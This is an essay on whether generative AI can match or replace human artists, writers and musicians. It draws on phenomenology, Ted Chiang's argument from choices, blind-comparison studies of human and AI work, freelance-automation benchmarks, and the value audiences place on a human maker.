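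Merleau-Ponty thought Cézanne worked slowly because he was trying to paint how things look to a person looking at them, which neither a camera nor the rules of perspective can capture. In one portrait of Cézanne's wife, the wallpaper border on one side of her body does not line up with the border on the other. This is geometrically wrong, but a line does look broken when it passes behind something wide. Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist and artist, makes a similar point in Adobe Research's *Researcher Spotlight*. A phone camera has one set of choices built in, and artists often make different ones to capture other aspects of how the world looks.

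On this account, Cézanne could not have planned the picture and then carried it out, because he found out how the scene looked by painting it. Merleau-Ponty wrote that there is only "a vague fever" before the work exists. Collingwood said something similar about emotion, but Merleau-Ponty is describing something outside the artist that other people can check.

In *Art as Experience* (1934), the American philosopher John Dewey divided experience into doing and undergoing. A painter puts down a stroke (doing), takes in its effect on the picture (undergoing), and chooses the next stroke based on what she sees. Dewey thought that a painter who does not take in the effect of each stroke cannot know where the work is going. He added that artists take the viewer's position while they work, so a painter's skill includes perceiving her own painting well.

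Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising AI, took his ideas about the body from Merleau-Ponty. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that people learn a skill by following rules and later stop relying on them. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one changes when the engine sounds and feels right, and may be unable to state a rule for it. Hertzmann describes skilled artists similarly in an interview with Bauman (2026), *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*. He says that people who know a tool deeply have learned it as an extension of their own ability to move and think, which is why good violinists do not want anyone to "improve" the position of the strings.

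Dreyfus concluded in the 1970s that computers could not match experts, because programmers would have to write down rules that experts do not use. That argument has aged badly, because today's models learn from examples and pick up regularities that nobody has written down, much as he said experts do. By 1992 he was also arguing that a network without a human body and human needs would treat the wrong things as similar and so generalise wrongly. The fluency of language models counts against this too. If he was right about anything that still matters to artists, the evidence is more likely to come from tasks that depend on looking.

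### Drawing a sitter, step by step

Suppose a magazine sends an illustrator to draw a retired nurse for a profile. She has charcoal, paper and an hour and a half.

1. **She decides what to attend to.** She cannot draw everything, so she half-closes her eyes to see the large shapes. She notices that the nurse tilts her head to the left, as if listening, and makes that the subject.
2. **She puts down a few light lines** for the shoulders, the tilt and the position of the eyes. Rules help here, such as the one that the eyes sit about halfway down the head.
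3. **She looks for errors.** The jaw is too heavy, because she drew the jaw she expected. She holds the charcoal at arm's length to measure it against the nose, and corrects it.
4. **The material does something she did not intend.** The charcoal skids on the paper and leaves a broken line along one sleeve. It looks better than the line she meant to draw, so she loosens the other sleeve to match.
5. **The sitter changes.** The nurse tires of posing and starts talking about night shifts, and her face comes alive. The illustrator rubs out the mouth and asks another question to keep her talking.
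6. **She stops,** because she judges that another ten minutes would make the drawing more accurate and less like the nurse.

An illustrator working from a photograph could do most of steps 2, 3 and 6, and a model could too, with varying success. Step 1 would be partly done already, because the photographer chose the angle and the moment. Step 5 needs two people in a room, and step 4 needs a material that resists, though a painter who works on a tablet also gives up much of that resistance.

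Much commissioned illustration is not drawn from life. An illustrator who draws a badger for a cereal box works from other people's photographs of badgers, as a generative model does. The argument from perception is therefore strongest for portraiture, reportage, live performance and photography that requires the photographer to be present. It is subtler for the cereal box, where an illustrator who has watched animals move may notice that the badger's legs are wrong.

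### What current models have, and what they lack

Current models take in images, sound and video as well as text. Some can generate a picture, take it back in as an image, compare it with the request and edit what does not match, which is a version of Dewey's cycle of doing and undergoing.

They differ in what they look at. A model usually compares its picture with a client's description or with recorded images, and cannot walk round the nurse or ask her about night shifts. A machine with a camera and an arm could in principle do some of this. In November 2024 a portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da, which has cameras for eyes, sold at auction for more than a million dollars. But that portrait also relied on records, because Turing died in 1954.

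Researchers can measure how well models see what is in front of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people find easy and that at least one leading model had already got wrong. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, which ask for the same thing with the details changed, and more than half of the families use pictures. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

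On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four tries, or 16 out of 16. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was right 91% of the time on a single try, scored 63%.

Some of this drop follows from requiring 16 out of 16 correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would achieve that only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The best models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking again would not have helped.

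Errors in seeing made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Models repeatedly made mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Letting a model reason for longer helped little on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-out-of-16 score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. An illustrator who finds a jaw too heavy is judging positions, the kind of task that caused the largest share of the models' mistakes.

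People taking the test alone with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions in the final set right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Among all the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics (76%), while the models did worst on vision. Kelly and colleagues picked questions because models failed them, so the test exaggerates how often a model would fail in everyday use. The test also asks only for written answers, so a model that miscounts keys may still draw a convincing face.

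Other tests have produced similar results. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine local cues into a single whole. On a set of 60 questions, three models scored between 18% and 30%, while the two people who took the same set averaged 67%. However, only seven people took part in total, the three models were not the strongest of late 2026, and the best model beat the human average on one of the 12 kinds of task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 short questions that people find easy to answer by looking.

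So P2 is partly true of perception, but the gap is one of degree and is closing fast. On the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the strict measure and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. It would therefore be risky for illustrators to rely on models continuing to have poor vision.

### Ted Chiang's argument from choices

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues that art results from making a great many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes only about a hundred, and the model has to supply the rest. It can approximate the average of other writers' choices, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative. This argument against AI art does not depend on how well models see.

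Chiang also rejects the idea that the large choices matter and the small ones are drudgery. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if every sentence were replaced with another that meant the same. In 2025 he told Andrew Erickson, in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that the problem is the controls. A pilot's yoke has to move in more ways than a steering wheel because an aeroplane moves in more ways than a car. A picture can vary in an enormous number of ways, and Photoshop lets an artist control many of them, but a short prompt controls few. He does not mind writers using AI for ideas. Philip K. Dick consulted the *I Ching*, a Chinese divination text, to plot *The Man in the High Castle*, but he still had to write the book.

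A writer at The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, objected that a model makes very different choices depending on the prompt, and that a user can prompt it repeatedly. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising his prompts as he went, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that someone who used a program with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist. But he adds that Miller could not get comparable results from later versions, and that companies have little reason to build tools that take months of work per picture.

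Miller's case also shows how hard it is to count creative choices. He kept about one image in 5,000. If each decision to keep or reject an image is a choice, he made about 5,000 choices per picture. If a choice is measured by how far it narrows the possibilities, picking one image from 5,000 takes about 12 yes-or-no answers. Two or three English words carry about as much information, based on the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per letter.

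Dewey offers a better criterion than a count: whether the maker takes in the result of each action and lets it guide the next. Miller did this one whole image at a time, while the illustrator does it stroke by stroke with her charcoal. Someone who repaints parts of a generated picture falls in between, and a client who types one line and accepts the first result does not do it at all. This makes authorship a matter of degree, which explains why Chiang's argument seems right about the client and wrong about Miller.

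Photography is a precedent for AI art. Chiang suspects that early photographs did not look like art because people could not yet see how many choices a photographer makes, and he thinks prompting does not offer a similar range of choices. Hertzmann (2018), in *Can Computers Create Art?*, expects AI to follow photography's course. Twenty years after the first practical processes appeared in 1839, the poet Charles Baudelaire warned that photography would supplant or corrupt art. No American art museum held a photography exhibition until 1910. Meanwhile, Hertzmann argues, cameras pushed painters away from realism and helped bring about modern art.

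Photography gave painting new subjects but took away much of its routine trade. By 1850 daguerreotypes (early photographs on metal plates) had replaced the etchings and lithographs of Roman ruins that tourists used to buy. In 1863 the painter and photographer Henri Le Secq said that photography had killed portraiture, "once the livelihood of the artist". Hertzmann told Bauman in 2026 that AI also differs from photography because people could always tell a photograph from a painting, but often cannot tell an AI picture from one made in an older way.

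A third reply to Chiang disputes his premise that art needs many choices. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (Wong, 2024) lists artists who gave up control on purpose. One made a Dada collage by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Conceptual art is a stronger counterexample. In 1967 the artist Sol LeWitt wrote that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art", and many of his wall drawings are short written instructions for other people to carry out. Museums collect these works, even though some of the instructions are shorter than the prompts Chiang dismisses.

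This refutes Chiang's claim as a definition of art, but it does little to show that prompting can replace an illustrator. Unlike someone buying a LeWitt, the magazine wants the small decisions about the tilt of the nurse's head and the line of her sleeve. Chiang's argument still holds for that kind of work, although nobody has shown that a model's small decisions must always be worse than a person's. He infers from how models learn that these decisions will be dull, and his description of them as averages fits the sameness that Thennal D K and Hatzel measured in stories. Blind comparisons can test the separate question of whether buyers find the results worse.

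Hertzmann considers people the authors whatever tools they use. He wrote in 2018 that "people using computers create art", and that no computer had ever been widely accepted as an author. He thinks art is a social act between people, so a computer cannot be an artist. Even if he is right, artists can still lose their jobs to AI. On his view, a marketing manager who generates the company's brochure may be its author (though the U.S. Copyright Office has concluded that prompts alone are not enough), but the illustrator who used to draw the brochure is still out of a job.

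### Taste as a testable ability

Miller's method and Dewey's both need someone who can tell a better picture from a worse one. Professionals now seem to be relying on this ability. Tsao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries*, reviewed 57 papers and found a general shift from making things to directing, selecting and refining what AI makes. People will have a lasting role in this work if models lack taste.

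Researchers can test a model's taste against a chosen standard. They collect pairs of works that experts have compared, ask the model which work in each pair is better, and count how often it agrees with the experts. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and 100% is unrealistic because experts disagree with one another.

Language models did poorly in early tests of judging creative writing. In a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative-writing experts assessed 48 stories using 14 yes-or-no tests, and the models' assessments did not correlate positively with theirs. In 2025 Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality, many of them comparing work that a professional had written or edited with unedited AI text. Leading general-purpose models did barely better than chance at matching these judgements, but a model the researchers trained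 on such comparisons agreed with the human judgements 74% of the time. When that model chose among AI drafts, experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time.

Models do better at predicting popular taste. LitBench, another test from 2025, compares models' choices with readers' votes on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum. The best general-purpose model matched the votes 73% of the time, and a specially trained one 78%. The two tests use different stories, so the gap between their results is only suggestive, and the models tested are well over a year old.

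The jump from near-guessing to 74% matters more than either figure because it shows that a model can learn a good part of expert taste from a few thousand recorded decisions, without a body or a career. A publisher that has kept its editors' verdicts on submissions could use them to train its own model to judge writing. Such a model learns to predict which of two finished texts an expert would prefer. Agreement rates on pairs do not measure other editorial work, such as telling a novelist that chapter four belongs in a different book.

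People do not have taste simply because they are human. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, ratings of AI stories fell after members of the public revised them. Taste protects people who have trained it and whose clients can tell the difference, a much smaller group than everyone who now earns money from creative work.

### Where creative professionals resist AI

If models lack embodied skill, practitioners might be expected to adopt AI least where the work depends most on the body. Tsao and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They narrowed 187 candidate papers, published between January 2022 and March 2025, to 57 and graded how far each field had adopted generative AI. Architecture mostly fell in the middle or above. The other three areas were graded as follows.

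| Area | High adoption | Low adoption or active resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual art and design | Graphic design, concept art, digital art | Traditional fine art, specialised craft |
| Writing | Content marketing, editorial support, research help | Literary fiction, personal essays, traditional poetry |
| Performing arts | Electronic music, experimental dance, audio engineering | Traditional dance, dramatic theatre, classical music |

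Tsao and colleagues explain the pattern by how fully people can write down the way the work is done and how digital the product is. Adoption is high in fields such as graphic design, where the method can be written down and the product is digital, and low in fields such as craft, where the knowledge is in the body and the product is physical.

Two entries, literary novelists and experimental dancers, fit badly. Novelists resist AI strongly, even though they work by typing and their product is a file. They seem to be defending a personal voice, which has more to do with lived experience than with the body. Experimental dancers work with their bodies as much as anyone does, yet they have taken to AI readily. Several studies in the review describe performers who look for glitches in a system's output, because an impossible movement can break their habits. The software gives a choreographer something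 to react to, much as the skidding charcoal did for the illustrator, and people still perform the dance. So embodied practice goes along with resistance mainly in fields that also prize tradition or authenticity.

Tsao and colleagues themselves wonder whether some talk of embodied and tacit knowledge is professional protectionism. They suggest that much paid creative work may be sophisticated pattern-matching, which AI does well. The studies they reviewed were in English, came largely from Western countries, and were mostly small, short and based on self-reports. These studies recorded whether artists want to use AI, so they cannot show whether it could do the artists' work.

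In all the fields, beginners tended to be enthusiastic about generative AI, while senior practitioners feared that the expertise they had spent their careers acquiring would lose its value. People with the most embodied skill have the most to lose from a tool that makes it unnecessary, so they would probably be sceptical whether or not they were right about what the tool can do.

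## Blind comparisons of human and AI work

In a blind comparison, researchers show judges works by people and by models without saying which is which, and ask them to guess the maker, pick the better work, or both. This keeps judges' hopes and fears about AI mostly out of the result. The two tasks measure different things. A listener who cannot tell a generated song from one recorded by people may still prefer one of them, and a reader who recognises a generated story may still enjoy it.

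According to P1 and P2, models lack something that good work needs. If that lack is noticeable in the text or sound, judges should prefer the human work even when they don't know who made it.

### Poems, pictures and songs

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared human and AI poetry in a 2024 paper, *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*. They took poems by ten well-known poets, including Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write others in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 people read five real poems and five imitations, and said whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the generated poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

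Porter and Machery suggested that the generated poems were easier to understand, and that readers who found a human poem obscure mistook its obscurity for a machine's error. Few participants read poetry regularly, so the experiment shows how occasional readers respond to a poem on a quick reading, which is very different from how T. S. Eliot's admirers read him.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with pictures in 2024. About 11,000 people sorted 50 images into human art and AI art. The typical score was 60%, and professional artists scored about 66%. Six of the ten best-liked pictures were AI-generated. Alexander had picked the AI images himself and favoured ones without obvious giveaways, so AI images used without this kind of selection would be easier to identify.

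For music, the best-known figure comes from a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, conducted by the pollster Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. People heard three tracks, and 97% failed to identify which were fully AI-generated. If passing meant being right about all three, one person in eight would have passed by guessing, so a pass rate of 3% is oddly low. Either listeners had firm but mistaken ideas about what AI music sounds like, or many of them declined to guess. The survey also used very few tracks, and others might have given a different figure. Deezer labels AI music on its service, so it has an interest in showing that listeners need the labels.

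These tests reflect the views of the general public, who buy songs and novels. But illustrators and novelists usually sell first to an art director or an editor, who has spent years judging such work and might notice what the public misses.

### Fifty authors and 28 trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared trained and untrained readers directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts, the usual advanced degree in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 per excerpt to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each excerpt, the writer had no time limit and received 20 passages by the author, a description of the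 author's style, and a detailed account, based on a real passage, of what happens in the scene.

Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and examples. The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the events of each passage, and trained each copy to write the passage from its description. They excluded the test passages from training and checked that the fine-tuned models had not simply copied their sources.

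The judges were the 28 writers, who never saw their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Each judge saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side, in random order, and chose the better written one. In separate trials the judge also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The trials produced 10,920 judgements.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58 times in 100, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the odds for the human excerpt are 42/58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is 1.38 divided by 0.72, or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means that readers have no preference, a higher ratio means they favour the AI writing, and a lower one means they favour the human writing. The ratio can make a preference look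 stronger than it is, because every choice for one excerpt is also a choice against the other and so counts twice. An odds ratio of 8 means that readers chose AI about three times in four, whereas odds of 8 would mean they chose it eight times in nine.

Each cell below gives the odds ratio, with the share of choices that went to AI in brackets.

| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
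|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained writers clearly preferred human writing to that of prompted models, but after fine-tuning they had a modest preference for the AI prose. The odds ratio was 1.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing AI between about 52% and 63% of the time. General readers thought AI wrote better in both conditions. The fine-tuned models were preferred on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, and training on more of an author's work made no visible difference.

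General readers leaned towards AI as a group but hardly agreed about particular pairs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement that chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08 for the prompted excerpts and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers. A novelist whose prose impresses other novelists therefore cannot count on the public to see the same merits, or even to agree among themselves about what makes it good.

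### Detection and cost

The researchers also ran the excerpts through Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. The higher Pangram rated an excerpt's likelihood of being AI-written, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Pangram's ratings were hardly related to general readers' choices.

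Chakrabarty and colleagues hid the labels, but a trained writer who has read a lot of chatbot prose might still recognise a prompted excerpt by its clichés and mark it down for being AI. Some of the rise from 27% to 58% may have happened because the trained writers could no longer guess the source. The experiment cannot separate this bias against AI from a dislike of the clichés themselves.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81, with a range of $25 to $276. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for the same number of words. Nearly all of the $81 is for training, so another 100,000 words from the same model would cost about $3. These figures exclude the planning, steering and editing needed to turn raw passages into a book, which would probably cost far more than the model.

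### How the judges explained their choices

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports on what appears to be the same contest, with the same number of trained writers and 131 general readers, so it is not an independent replication. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Both figures are further from 50% than those in the table, perhaps because they are based on the majority vote of three experts in each comparison.

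It also gives the judges' reasons. General readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Models do very well by the general readers' standard because chatbots are trained to produce plain, well-organised prose.

The researchers then interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their favourites were AI-generated. Many said they were no longer sure they could tell good AI prose from good human prose, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Several responded by rethinking what writing is for, putting less weight on the quality of the result and more on the process and intention behind it. Nick Cave made the same shift in his letters between 2023 and 2026. This may be the right view of writing, but the writers came to it after losing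 on quality, their original standard.

### What 450 words leave out

The thousands of judgements behind the fine-tuning result cover only 30 AI-written excerpts, one from each model. The researchers paired each of these with three human excerpts.

The task also favoured the model. The MFA writers imitated another author's voice after reading 20 passages, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. Young novelists train to develop their own voice, and they aren't hired to imitate Sally Rooney. The experiment shows that a model can beat them at pastiche, but it doesn't compare the model with Rooney or with the same young writers working on their own novels.

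Chakrabarty and colleagues also used short excerpts, partly because the models of the time could not keep a plot and a theme going across thousands of words. They argue that a good excerpt is a building block of a good book. That is true of sentences, but a novel also depends on things no excerpt contains, such as a remark on page 30 that means something different on page 300.

All three models date from 2024, and there is less evidence on newer ones. In March 2026 the *New York Times* ran an online quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat this as independent support. It does suggest that the general readers' preference wasn't just a result of who was sampled, but the quiz takers were self-selected, and different passages could easily have reversed the narrow majority. Blind tests of longer fiction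 are scarce, no doubt partly because a judge needs days to read each novel. The closest is Li and colleagues' comparison of complete short stories, in which raters found GPT-4 Turbo's more creative than those of amateurs.

Researchers have also tested whether machines can tell human writing from AI writing. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories written for 10,272 prompts with five models' stories for the same prompts, describing each story by 304 features of its narrative choices. A classifier using these features scored 93.9% on a standard accuracy measure at separating human stories from AI ones, even after editing had removed the usual stylistic giveaways. By these features, the five models' stories were similar to one another and very different from the human ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4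 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts written by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models.

So prompted models still write in a recognisable way in late 2026. But buyers may not notice the difference that software finds, or care about it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram caught nearly all of the prompted excerpts, but general readers still thought those excerpts were better written.

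### Whole commissions

A client usually sends a brief and some files and expects finished work in a usable format, rather than choosing between two passages. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describes a test built around this kind of work. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most found through the marketplace Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories, including graphic design, animation, audio production, architecture and product design. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

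An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps on its own, receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

The latest published scores, from mid-2026, are much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the current figure is probably higher.

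One project is to redraw a client's engagement ring with a different stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5 came much closer than earlier models but made the prongs crudely. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only the recorded voiceover. A third is to produce a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety says that a client would have rejected Fable 5's work on all three projects.

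Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard page lists why the earlier agents failed. The work was amateurish in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete in 35.7%, corrupt or in the wrong file format in 17.6%, and inconsistent in 14.8%, for example with a house changing shape from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. Missing files and truncated videos are ordinary failures of workmanship that have little to do with lived experience, and engineers are well placed to reduce them. Part of the 2026 improvement came from giving the models professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission.

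The agents succeeded mostly at creative work: sound effects, separating a voice from its backing track, logos and advertising images. Longer jobs were no harder for them than short ones. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but cannot yet transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Freelancers who sell logos are therefore more at risk of being replaced than the overall success rate of 15.8% suggests, while those who transcribe music are less at risk.

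AI's cost advantage is also smaller here than for prose. The researchers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project, while the median fee for the human work was $200. Most projects finished below the cap, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, but on small jobs a freelancer could still compete on price with an agent working at full effort.

The index is not a blind comparison, because the evaluators know which work is the professional's. The standard is also demanding because the freelancers chose which past projects to offer, and presumably did not offer their worst. The scoring does not account for clients who would happily accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price, and many of the clients that illustrators are losing may be like that.

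In other respects the index is easier than a freelancer's job. The researchers left out projects that involved dealing with the client or doing physical work, such as photography on location. The brief is complete before the agent starts, so the agent never has to question a client or help them work out what they want. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make this objection to the index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but say that high scores would not mean that AI can do a whole profession.

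Brand and Burnham work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tried the models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these two newer models and four others all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A designer would still have to finish a design that meets two-thirds of the requirements, though perhaps in fewer hours.

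### Blind preference and the first two premises

Trained writers slightly preferred the excerpts written by fine-tuned models, which had no lived experience. Taken at face value, this result means that P1 and P2 cannot both hold for short literary passages. Either such passages don't need what people bring, or the models had it.

A blind test cannot show whether a model has what people bring to writing or can write well without it, and there is a case for each. A model fine-tuned on Margaret Atwood's books learned to write like her from sentences she had chosen, so in a sense it had her contribution second-hand. A defender of the human-contribution argument can still say that good prose originally had to come from a person, but that does nothing for Atwood's income, since the researchers got her contribution for the price of her e-books.

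The test also left out much of what people are supposed to contribute. The instructions described what happens in each scene, based on the author's own passage, so neither the models nor the MFA writers had to think of anything to write about. Li and colleagues found that a person's plan was what made AI stories more varied. Both sets of excerpts were craft in Collingwood's terms, so a model's success at them doesn't show whether it could make what he called art.

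Judges who compare works two at a time also can't detect the sameness that Doshi and Hauser and others have measured. They would have to read many novels by one model and say whether they wanted another.

How much the general readers' votes matter for P1 depends on what "good" means. If it means what trained readers value, then prompted models fall well short, as P2 predicts, and P1 is doubtful only for fine-tuned models. If it means what most readers enjoy, models were already ahead in 2024. For a working novelist, which meaning matters depends partly on who is paying, since literary magazine editors are trained readers and the people who buy thrillers at airports mostly aren't.

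Blind tests also deliberately remove the value readers place on who made a work, which is a large part of a memoir's appeal. When people would pay for a connection with the maker, a blind preference is not evidence for or against human creators.

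## Social connection and the value of a human maker

Many people want more from a song than its sound. Alex Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, describes playing an album by the band Geese over and over, then looking up where the band got its name and why one track loops a Ukrainian choir. The music meant more to Imas with each thing learned. Imas accepts that an AI might one day make an album that good, but doubts that it would replace the band, because listeners are "entering into a relationship with the artist".

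If that is right, a human premium could keep musicians in work even if models matched them in every blind comparison.

People mean different things by the relationship between maker and audience. For Tolstoy it was communication, in which one person passes a feeling to another. For memoir readers it is closer to testimony, because they want to know that somebody lived through the events. It can also be admiration for an achievement, which is why chess fans follow Magnus Carlsen's games even though a free phone app would beat him. At a concert, performers and audience can affect each other because they share a room.

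AI undermines some of these more than others. A model cannot give a first-hand account of living through something. But a shy person can already express a feeling with a stranger's verse in a greeting card, and a generated verse would work too, because the sincerity comes from the sender.

### Forgeries, ghostwriters and anonymous artists

In 1937 a leading expert declared *The Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The painting's reputation collapsed, although the picture had not changed.

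In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that nothing was wrong with how van Meegeren's fake Vermeer looked. He thought that its being a forgery was no more relevant to its beauty than its price or the painter's age, so anyone who found it beautiful before van Meegeren confessed had no reason to stop. Lessing thought the painting lacked originality, because Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting light in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren reused it nearly three hundred years later.

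Denis Dutton, another philosopher, answered in 1979 that we appreciate an artwork partly for what the artist did. He treated every artwork as a performance, and said that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. Someone amazed by a fast piano recording will feel differently on learning that engineers sped it up. Something similar happened with the English pianist Joyce Hatto, who died in 2006. Critics had praised a long series of CDs released under her name, but in 2007 it emerged that her husband had copied them from other pianists' recordings and altered the speed of some. Listeners could at least admire the pianists who had really played, but a recording generated by a model has no pianist to admire.

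Dutton's account explains why someone who enjoyed a song can be disappointed to learn that AI generated it. Lessing's account is less useful to working professionals, because few book covers or film scores are original in the way Vermeer's paintings were.

In his 1930s essay on art and mechanical reproduction, Walter Benjamin used "aura" to mean the authority an original has from existing in one place, with its own history of owners and damage. He thought photography and film were making it wither. Yet people still pay enormous sums for originals. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) asks why, when anyone can download or 3D-print an identical copy, and notes that the art market depends on a stark division between originals and copies. Psychologists have found that ordinary people make this distinction too. In research led by George Newman and reported by the Yale Daily News, people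 thought that a recreated artwork loses part of its creator's essence.

But a novel has no original in this sense, since every copy is equally the novel. Aura therefore helps painters far more than writers or songwriters.

Pop audiences have long accepted that singers perform other people's songs. Frank Sinatra wrote almost none of his, and few fans minded. But in 1990 the duo Milli Vanilli lost their Grammy after their producer admitted that they had not sung on their records. People seem to object when performers have not done what they appeared to do, which fits Dutton's view. Because the fans' bond is with the star, they may stay if the star starts using a model to write lyrics, and the songwriter may lose the work.

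Audiences also don't need to know who the maker is. Millions of people love the novels of Elena Ferrante, a pseudonym, and many of them objected when a journalist tried to unmask her in 2016. But they did assume that somebody wrote the books. Audiences may make the same assumption about AI work they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers to Scott Alexander's picture test. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap appeared for both AI-made and human-made favourites. People with the lowest opinion of AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time. In every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of respondents chose an AI picture that they believed a person had made.

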